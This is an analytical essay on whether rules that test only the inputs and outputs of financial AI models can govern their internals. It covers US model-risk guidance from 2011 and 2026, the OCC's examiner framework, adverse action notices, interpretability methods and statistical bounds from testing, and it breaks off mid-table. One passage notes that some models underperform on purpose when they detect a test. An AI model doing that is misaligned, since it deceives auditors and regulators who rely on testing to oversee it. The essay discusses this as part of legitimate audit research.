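# Can Rules That Test Inputs and Outputs Govern What Happens Inside Financial AI Models?

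## What compliance rules check and what happens inside a model

Banks and other lenders use models to decide who gets a loan, what interest to charge, and how much money to set aside for defaults. A model is any procedure that turns data into an estimate or a decision, from a scorecard with a dozen weighted questions to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union expect lenders to show that these models are sound and fair, and that someone can explain what they do. Most of the evidence lenders provide concerns the input data, the decisions, and statistics over many decisions.

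For a scorecard, evidence about inputs and outputs leaves out little, since anyone can read the dozen weights. A lender that holds a neural network's weights can print them too, but no one can tell from the printout why one applicant got a mortgage and the next did not. Can rules that test inputs and outputs govern what such a network does in between?

The question is most pressing in finance because lenders cannot put it off. In the interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), a consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not get approval. Yet banks are adopting AI faster than they are meeting that standard. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI tools now score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*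 (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey in which 76% of banks expected autonomous AI decisions, though that figure may be high because SAS and Microsoft, which helped produce the survey, sell such systems. Many banks also buy these systems from vendors. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026) describes these banks as accountable for decision-making that they did not design and have no real insight into.

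Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are not yet the usual way to score credit. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) notes that these models tend to perform worse than established credit models on tables of numbers. Their strength is text, such as bank statements and letters, so several researchers have proposed hybrids in which a language model reads the documents and a conventional model calculates the score. Any bias in how the language model reads the documents would then carry over into the score.

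### Four things an examiner can look at

A compliance framework is the set of laws, supervisory guidance and in-house policies that a model must satisfy, together with the evidence that counts as satisfying them. Several frameworks can apply to the same system. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a European bank with a credit scoring system. The bank must comply with the EU's AI Act, which covers risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. It must also comply with separate laws on operational resilience and network security, and with data protection law on automated decisions. The AI Act requires the bank to demonstrate that it meets its duties, so compliance depends heavily on what the bank has to show.

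A compliance check can examine four things. The first is the **inputs**, meaning which fields the model receives, where they came from, and whether they include race or sex. Checking inputs is easy and catches obvious violations, but a name or postcode can serve as a proxy for a field the lender left out.

**Outputs** are the individual decisions. An output audit feeds a model chosen inputs and judges its decisions without examining its internals. A well-designed audit can find a lot. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents that process mortgage applications, inserted transfers from named people into bank statements and recorded which transfers the agents labelled as foreign. Across seven models, the agents labelled as foreign 15.7% of transfers from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names.

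An **aggregate metric** is a statistic over many decisions, such as an approval rate by group or an error rate. The clearest example of a rule built on aggregate metrics is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by race, by sex, and by the two combined. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. An auditor can compute these figures without examining how the tool produced any score.

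The **internals** are what the model computes between input and output. In a neural network, these are its weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which are the same for every applicant. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from each application using those weights.

### How a language model turns an application into a decision

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in their own name, gave loan applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly downloadable Google model. Each prompt listed the applicant's name, credit score, income, county, loan amount, and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's price), then asked for the letter A to approve or B to deny.

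Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this model. Each layer does two jobs. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at one token come to reflect the tokens before it, and a small network then reworks the numbers at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the running list and hands it on. (Researchers call that running list the residual stream.)

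Attention in these models looks only backwards. The last token in the prompt is therefore the one place where the name, the credit score and everything else can come together, and the model produces its answer from the numbers there. A final step converts those numbers into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Left alone, the model might answer with any word at all, so the experimenters set every score except those for A and B to minus infinity. Writing z for a score, the rule is then

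approve if z(A) > z(B), with margin M = z(A) − z(B).

The margin M measures confidence and converts to a probability of approval as 1 / (1 + e^−M). For example, if A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2, the margin is 0.8 and the probability of approval is about 69%.

The model reduces thousands of activations per layer to one of two letters, so anyone who sees only an A cannot tell whether the margin was 0.8 or 8. Very different internal states can produce the same letter, which is how Tripathy and Buckmann could find equal decisions alongside unequal internal states. A conventional neural credit model doesn't use tokens, but it also reduces many intermediate numbers to one score.

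### Who gets to see what

An examiner's access determines how much of this they can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows its terms for types of access from software testing and adds a category for everything around the model.

| Access | What the examiner gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs, nothing else | Test sets, matched applications, hand-written attacks |
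| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Searches for failures that use the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, and the ability to alter or retrain the model | Study of internal mechanisms, stronger attacks, retraining to expose dormant behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, source code, results of internal tests | Checks on data and method, better-aimed tests |

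Usage varies, most of all for "grey-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for someone who has the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system but none of the model's internals, typically a company running another firm's model. A bank that rents a language model from a vendor fits this description, so it may be unable to hand over internals even if a supervisor demands them. The same work classes an outside regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong as black-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, argues that an audit of a firm further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

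Cen and Alur argue that an examiner needs at least black-box access to a model. Documents, training data and design plans describe how a developer made the model, but the same data or design can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. The examiner therefore has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component. A crash test exposes no trade secrets and works on any make of car, and testers can run it before the first sale. They concede that querying doesn't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

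Casper and colleagues stress a different limit. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, by producing one, but cannot guarantee that none exists unless the auditor makes further assumptions. A model may even satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying processing remains biased. Google took the opposite side in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as its example. (Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.)

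### Explanations from outside and from inside

Access also determines what kind of explanation anyone can give. A post-hoc explanation is computed after a decision has been made, usually by varying the inputs and watching the outputs. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), written by two Barclays analysts in a personal capacity, lists the common tools for explaining credit scores. One is SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a score among input fields such as income and debt. Another is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour for inputs close to one applicant's.

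These tools scale easily and need no access to the model's weights, but their explanations can be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the model did. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites work in which SHAP attributed decisions to harmless features when they actually rested on a sensitive attribute. Asking a language model for its reasons does not solve this problem. Casper and colleagues report that the justifications models write tend not to match the processing that produced their answers.

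Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a network's behaviour by its internal components and representations. It needs white-box access or something close to it. Three of its tools matter for finance.

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to see whether the decision changes. A researcher might run matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, average the difference in activations between the two groups, scale it, and add it while the model processes a new application. If the decision flips, that direction can influence decisions, but it may not have influenced the decision the model made without steering.

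A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network designed to separate them. It learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given input. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features, so that each feature will ideally match one thing a person can name, such as "missed payment".

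A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the behaviour transfers too. The known circuits perform simple tasks, such as copying a token or comparing two strings of text.

These interpretability methods are not mature engineering. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, typically predicting a single next token, and that plain prompting or retraining often controls a model better than interpretability methods do. In credit, the tools work best on decisions that are a single next token, such as a mortgage decision reduced to the letter A or B, rather than on agents that gather documents, query databases and draft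 memos. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full mechanistic understanding of such agents as far beyond current capabilities, and predicts that compliance will depend on reconstructing their inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes.

### Two models that agree 3,000 times

An output test shows how a model treats the cases tested, but it can miss a rule that none of those cases triggers. In a hypothetical example, a lender has two credit models, Plain and Plus. Plus works the same way as Plain, except that it also refuses any applicant whose bank statement shows maternity pay and whose loan exceeds 90% of the property's price. The lender runs both models on 3,000 past applications. None of the applications meets both conditions, so the models agree every time.

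Both models receive the same fields and make the same decisions, so their approval rates by group and their error rates are identical. No statistic computed from the 3,000 decisions can distinguish the models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses information theory to make the general point that rescoring or regrouping test results cannot add evidence that the test did not collect.

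The clean run is still worth something, and simple arithmetic says how much. Let p be the share of applications that would trigger a fault. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in n of them is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n for small p.

This is the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval and works well when n is above 30. For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so a lender that makes a million decisions could refuse up to 1,000 people under the extra rule without contradicting its test results. If the rule applied to one application in 10,000,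 all 3,000 tests would come back clean about 74% of the time, and the million decisions would include about 100 wrongful refusals. To lower the bound to one in a million, the lender would need three million clean tests.

Testing outputs can bound how often a fault appears, but it doesn't settle whether the fault exists. For common faults the bound is good enough, and Kaur is right not to dismiss such testing as worthless. By Kaur's formula, a clean run of 520 tests raises the odds of a 0.5% fault rate over a 1% rate about fourteenfold. The same run raises the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3.

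The bound also holds only if future applications resemble the tested ones. If the lender drew its 3,000 cases from last year's customers and then starts advertising to first-time buyers with small deposits, loans above 90% of the price become common, and the 0.1% bound no longer applies. Even if the mix of applications stays the same, the average can mislead. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 test applicants had maternity pay on their statements. For that group the bound is 3/60, or 5%, which is fifty times the overall bound.

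Choosing the right test matters more than running many. A single application with maternity pay and a 95% loan would expose Plus. Kaur makes the same point about testing in general: one trial that nearly always fails a bad model and nearly always passes a good one can provide as much evidence as thousands of undirected prompts. The difficulty is knowing which test to run. An auditor might find it by a lucky guess or by knowing the law well (maternity is an obvious thing to try). Documents or the model's internals might also point to the problem, which an ordinary output test could then confirm.

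A regulator who prefers to judge outcomes can reasonably argue that a rule in the model has no effect on applicants if it never fires, and that if it starts to fire often, the effect will show in the lender's live decisions. Regulators also judge loan officers without inspecting their brains. Cen and Alur add that staff who know they are under audit can misstate how they would decide, whereas a model will behave in the audit as it does in practice. This claim is safer for a scoring network than for a large language model because, as Kaur notes, some models can underperform on purpose when they detect a test.

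The reply is strongest where faults are frequent, evenly spread and easy to correct. It is weaker where a rare fault always falls on the same few people, or where an outsider who learns the trigger can cause the fault at will. It is weakest where the law covers the reason for a refusal as well as the pattern of refusals, as a ban on disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait) does. Plus contains a forbidden reason from its first day in use, even if no one has triggered it yet.

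### What would have to be true

Whether output rules are enough depends on three separate questions. The first is legal: whether current rules require any information about internals, or whether inputs, outputs and aggregate metrics count as a full account of a model. The second is whether outputs can reveal whatever matters about internals, given enough well-aimed queries. Experiments that gave auditors different amounts of access to the same models bear on this question. The third is whether anyone can examine internals reliably enough to enforce a rule, so that two competent examiners with the same model would reach the same verdict and a bank could contest it.

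A rulebook that never mentions a model's internals has no gap if outputs reveal what matters. Otherwise, the case for looking inside still depends on how well the tools for doing so work. Sengupta and colleagues, who favour building models for inspection from the start, warn of "explanation theater", or compelling accounts of how a model works that fail under scrutiny. A rule requiring evidence about internals that nobody could yet check would give banks an incentive to produce such accounts.

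## Bank supervisors' guidance on models, 2011 to 2026

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their guidance on model risk management is the main text for these banks on how to check a model. Model risk management means validating, monitoring and governing models so that errors and misuse do not cause losses. The guidance describes good practice for bankers and bank examiners, but it is not law.

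It would be easy to assume that such guidance covers only outputs. The 2011 version went further.

### The 2011 guidance covered processing

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011, as SR 11-7 and Bulletin 2011-12 respectively. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, or even one expert's judgment, as long as the output was a number. A scorecard fits this definition easily, but a language model that answers A or B less so, although it chooses the letter using numerical scores. A footnote still called for a rigorous control process for methods outside the definition.

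The letter told banks to validate "inputs, processing, outputs, and reports", whether they built the models or bought them from vendors. Processing is what happens between input and output, so the guidance covered models' internals. It also called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates.

Validation had three core elements. The first, conceptual soundness, covers whether a model's design and construction make sense, including the evidence for its methods and choice of variables. Ongoing monitoring checks that a model in use still performs as intended when products, customers or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened.

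A small invented example shows what a review of conceptual soundness can find. A lender estimates the risk of default from debt payments as a percentage of income (D), payments missed in the past year (M) and years in the current job (Y):

z = −4 + 0.05D + 0.8M − 0.1Y, and the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^−z).

For an applicant with D = 40, M = 1 and Y = 2, z is −1.4 and the estimated risk is about 20%. If the fitting software had returned a coefficient of −0.8 for missed payments instead of 0.8, the same applicant's estimated risk would be about 5%, and every further missed payment would lower it. A validator who read the formula would notice the minus sign in seconds.

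Outcomes analysis might not catch the error. The lender's records cover only people it approved, and a loan officer who approved someone with missed payments probably had a good reason, such as large savings. Approved borrowers with missed payments may therefore have defaulted less often than other approved borrowers, so the records would appear to confirm the wrong sign.

Outcomes analysis works well for common errors. If a model predicts a 3% default rate on 1,000 loans, the bank should expect about 30 defaults. If the loans default independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5.4, so 45 defaults would be nearly three standard deviations too high, and the bank would have reason to adjust or rebuild the model. Defaults cluster in recessions, so the real margin should be wider. Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If half the loans went to first-time buyers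 and half to people moving house, with 25 defaults in the first group and 5 in the second, the total would still be 30.

Outcomes analysis has another weakness, particular to lending, that more data would not fix. A refused applicant never gets the loan, so there is no repayment record to compare with the forecast. The hypothetical model that refuses some applicants with maternity pay could therefore run for ten years without any of those refusals counting against it. A review of conceptual soundness might find the rule behind them, provided that someone can read the model.

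### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued its version as SR 26-2, with a cover letter titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as a shift toward a more flexible, principles-based approach.

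The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, applies to fewer systems and fewer banks. It limits the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

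A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI, which includes language models, produces text or other content, and agentic AI carries out tasks by taking actions of its own. Banks are to govern such systems under their general risk management practices. The guidance still covers other neural networks. In the hybrid credit systems that researchers have proposed, it would therefore cover the conventional model that calculates the score but not the language model that reads the bank statements.

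The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner can no longer criticise a bank merely for skipping a step in it. Supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. For instance, banks must still tell applicants why they were refused, because a separate law requires it.

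For the question of internals, the most important changes are in the validation clauses.

| Clause | 2011 letter | 2026 guidance | Does it reach internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to validate | Inputs, processing, outputs and reports | Whether the model performs as expected, its reliability and its limits | In 2011 yes; in 2026 not by name |
| Conceptual soundness | Design, construction, evidence for methods and variables | Design, construction and developmental testing; for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than reviewing theory | In 2011 yes; in 2026 it can |
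| Outcomes analysis | Outputs against what happened | The same | No |
| Ongoing monitoring | Performance in use, with a review of each model at least once a year | Performance in use, at a frequency that suits the model | No |
| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand how the model operates | "Adequate" | In 2011 indirectly; in 2026 unclear |
| Vendor models | The same validation as in-house models | The same principles, though the bank may lack code, data or method | Only as far as the vendor allows |

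The word "explainability" does not appear in the 2026 guidance. The closest term is "interpretability measures", which the agencies list under conceptual soundness but do not define. They also present these measures as an alternative to benchmarking, which compares a model with other models. In the 2011 letter, benchmarking was part of ongoing monitoring and meant comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from alternatives. The 2026 guidance lists it as a way to assess conceptual soundness, so a comparison of outputs can now serve as evidence on the one element of validation that used to require examining the model's design.

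The agencies also narrowed what counts as model risk. In 2011 they defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs, and their examples included damage to the bank's reputation. In 2026 they defined it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under the newer definition, a model's mistake in refusing an applicant counts as model risk only if the refusal costs the bank money.

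That narrower aim supports relying on outcomes. If supervisors want to know whether a bank will lose money on its loans, the losses are the best evidence. They will appear whatever the model computes internally, though perhaps late, since a mortgage can take years to go bad. The argument does not apply to fair lending, where the law covers the reason for a refusal and a wrongful refusal leaves no loss to measure.

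In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In September, generative AI was still outside federal model-risk guidance, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

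On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed the excluded systems, though only for its own staff. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, gives examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, a usage that a presidential order required of federal agencies. The OCC says that its April guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to generative or agentic AI.

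Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that the OCC called its framework for examiners the first of its kind. The framework creates no duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But Schroeder reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, so the framework may still influence what they do.

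The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". Two components, human control and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
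| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Human control, either by approving actions beforehand or by watching and stepping in; cybersecurity; model risk management; compliance; data governance; privacy |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
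| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

A bank may rank its AI systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has given them and how closely people supervise them, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The more serious the consequences, the stronger the case for limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

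This is a sensible way to decide how much effort a system deserves. A language model that rejects mortgage applications would rightly rank high on consequences. But a bank could put the extra effort into ten times as many output tests or into a study of the model's activations, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either. The April guidance, by contrast, treats complexity as something that raises a model's inherent risk.

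The November framework does mention opacity. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a system, along with reversibility, financial impact and data sensitivity. On compliance, the OCC acknowledges that complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules, but adds that a bank's legal obligations stay the same.

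The model risk component restores part of what the April footnote left out. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems, but a bank may adapt how much it checks, how often and how independently. Reasons to adapt include random variation in a model's answers and reliance on vendors that keep updating their models. Such updates are a problem for every kind of output test, because a bank whose model passes 3,000 tests in March has learned little about the version its vendor installs in April.

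Examiners judge how rigorous, frequent and independent testing should be by how much the model's use matters. Documentation and auditability belong to the assurance pillar, which is meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. For example, a record that a loan officer reviewed every refusal shows that the control operated, but it may contain nothing about why the model recommended refusal.

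The framework goes furthest beyond aggregate metrics in performance monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, this includes monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as for average performance. This is an improvement because averages hide such events. It works best for failures that are easy to recognize, such as a payment to the wrong account. A wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal, so a monitor would need some other reason to flag it.

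### State supervisors and other countries

State banking agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 their umbrella group published a guide that lists questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk. Unlike the federal guidance of April, it covers generative AI, as PYMNTS notes. Many of these banks are small, so they fall below the $30 billion threshold at which the federal agencies expect their own guidance to matter most. Questions and documents give examiners only outside-the-box access, so they still rely on the bank or its vendor to describe the model.

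Guidance in other countries covers more kinds of systems. Britain's SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, so a system that drafts a credit memo can qualify. Canada's final Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027 and includes machine learning in its definition of a model. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents as well as older methods.

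### What conceptual soundness can mean for a neural network

Applying a guideline to a neural network does not make its processing readable. The check on the minus sign worked because each number in the formula stood for something. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, has about 12 billion weights. Reading one weight a second would take a validator about 380 years and still would not show how the model treats missed payments, because no single weight stands for them.

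A validator can still examine how the developers made the network. For example, the validator can check whether the loans in the training data resemble today's applications, or whether the developers trained the network to predict default within a year when the bank cares about the whole life of the loan. Much of the guidance on conceptual soundness concerns choices like these, and reviewing them can uncover serious mistakes. But as Cen and Alur point out, the same design and data can yield different models, so the resulting model can be unsound even if the design was good.

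Some designs guarantee a property of the result. Developers can build a credit network so that an extra missed payment never lowers the estimated risk, whatever patterns the training data contain. The validator then gets the same assurance that the sign in the formula gave, without inspecting the weights. This works only if the network receives "missed payments" as an input field. A language model reading a bank statement receives words, so developers have no such field to constrain.

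For everything else, a bank following the 2026 text would turn to interpretability measures or benchmarking. The agencies don't define these measures, so a SHAP chart, which divides a score among the input fields, would probably count. An experiment that adds a vector to the network's activations might also count, but the chart takes far less work and needs only black-box access. Benchmarking also needs only black-box access. A bank could run its network and its old scorecard on the same applications and investigate where they disagree. Even if the two agree, the network could contain a rule like the one in Plus.

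Both the 2011 and 2026 guidance cover more than a model's outputs, although the 2026 text comes closer to being purely output-based. It still includes design and construction in conceptual soundness. For a large network, the guidance is close to purely output-based in practice. Apart from the review of how developers built the model, the evidence a bank can most easily offer on conceptual soundness comes from varying inputs and comparing outputs.

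The agencies have a reasonable defence. They wrote that these assessments "may be more practical" for some models, and for a large network they plainly are. A rule that demanded a theory of how 12 billion weights work together would either keep such models out of banking or lead banks to file theories that no examiner could check. But keeping them out of some decisions is a serious option, and the 2011 letter came close to it. Under that letter, if a bank could not use a key validation tool, senior managers were to take steps such as restricting the model's use or relying on other models.

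The guidance is harder to apply to vendor models, because the bank may have no weights to examine. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology, but still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness. Under the 2011 rules, according to the analytics company RiskSpan, vendors supplied test results showing that the model worked as expected, and banks compared the model's outputs with their own outcomes. Where feasible, validators added benchmarking, sensitivity analysis (changing one input at a time) or stress tests. Apart from any documents the vendor supplies, all of this is evidence about outputs.

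A bank in that position can still limit what the model decides. It could use a rented language model to find the salary payments in a bank statement, have a clerk check a sample against the originals, and leave the approval to a scorecard whose weights anyone can read. The clerk can tell whether the model found the right payments without knowing how it found them. If the bank asked the same model whether to lend, the clerk could not check its answer this way, because the statement doesn't contain the correct answer to that question.

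## The duty to tell refused applicants why

An American lender that refuses an application for credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which gives the reasons or explains how to get them. Unlike the supervisors' guidance on models, this duty is law, and it makes no exception for generative AI. It also applies to what happens inside a model, because the notice must give the reasons that actually counted in the decision. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore be able to say something true about how the network processed each application it refuses.

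### What the notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. In 1976, Congress added a duty to notify applicants of credit decisions. Under the Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either send its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. The same duty applies when a lender revokes credit or offers substantially less than the applicant requested. Any statement of reasons must give the "specific reasons" for the action.

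Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, adds that the statement must give the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender bases a refusal on a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor (the commentary's example is the age of a car) even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

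A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against a refused applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without "too short". The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. When a model has named input fields, the lender must therefore state truthfully which inputs mattered but need not describe the mechanism. If a network combines income and postcode in some complicated way, for example, naming those two inputs is enough.

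Congress had two purposes in requiring lenders to explain refusals. A lender that must explain its decisions is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who knows the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake in the record. An explanation that gives false reasons achieves neither purpose.

Sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "bankruptcy" and "length of employment", followed by "Other, specify". Ticking the closest item does not satisfy the duty if the lender used a different factor. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

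### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The bureau twice applied these rules to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own method is no defence. In a footnote, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

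The CFPB (2024) called for more specific reasons in Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following April. If an algorithm rejects applicants because of their profession, the CFPB explained, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it predicts income.

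The same problem could arise in a hybrid credit system. Suppose the language model passes the label "unstable income" to the conventional model, which refuses the loan. A notice that gives "unstable income" as the reason looks accurate, because the conventional model scored that factor. But if the language model chose the label because the applicant's wages came from a theatre, the notice omits the actual reason for the refusal.

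Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both, along with 65 other documents, on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The notice gave general reasons, such as the burden on firms and the bureau's plan to do less enforcement, and did not single out either circular's reading of the law as wrong. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the bureau will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

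The duty itself still applies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official commentary. A final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test", which concerns disparate impact, from Regulation B but kept the notice requirements and the ban on disparate treatment.

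The legal loss is therefore fairly small. The circulars were statements of policy that created no duties of their own, and most of their conclusions follow from the regulation and its commentary. The footnote on validation is harder to replace. The commentary requires lenders to give accurate reasons but not to check their explanation software against their models, though it's hard to see how else they could know that the reasons are accurate.

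Colorado will require more disclosure of inputs from 1 January 2027. Banks there must then show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. That will help people find errors, but they still won't know which data mattered.

### How lenders compute reasons

Neither the Act nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find one. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. It can also make the same comparison using the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results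 substantially similar to either of these.

The two methods can disagree even for the simplest scorecard. Let a be years in the current job and b years of credit history, with

score = 2a + 3b and a pass mark of 15.

An applicant with 1 year in the job (a = 1) and 2 years of credit history (b = 2) scores 8 and is refused. Suppose people who narrowly pass average 4 years in the job and 3 years of credit history. The applicant loses 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 points to them on the job and 3 × (3 − 2) = 3 points on credit history, so the job is the main reason for the refusal. Now suppose most applicants pass comfortably, and the average across all applicants is 4 years in the job and 5 years of credit history. Compared with that average, the applicant loses 6 points on the job and 9 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason.

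The applicant and the model are the same in both cases, and the commentary accepts both comparisons. The lender could list both factors if there were only two, but with thirty factors and room for four, the choice of comparison determines which reasons the lender leaves out.

Subtraction stops working when factors interact, as they do in a neural network. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method for such models at the bank Wells Fargo. It uses Shapley values, the game-theory formula behind SHAP. The lender picks an approved reference profile and changes the applicant's factors to the reference values one at a time, recording how much each change improves the score. It repeats this for every possible order of changes and averages the results. (The method usually works on the log-odds of default, but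 points are easier to follow.)

Suppose the scorecard also rewards the combination of a steady job and a long credit history:

score = 2a + 3b + ab.

The applicant now scores 10, and a reference profile with a = 4 and b = 3 scores 29, so the gap to explain is 19 points.

| Order of changes | Points from a (job) | Points from b (credit history) |
|---|---|---|
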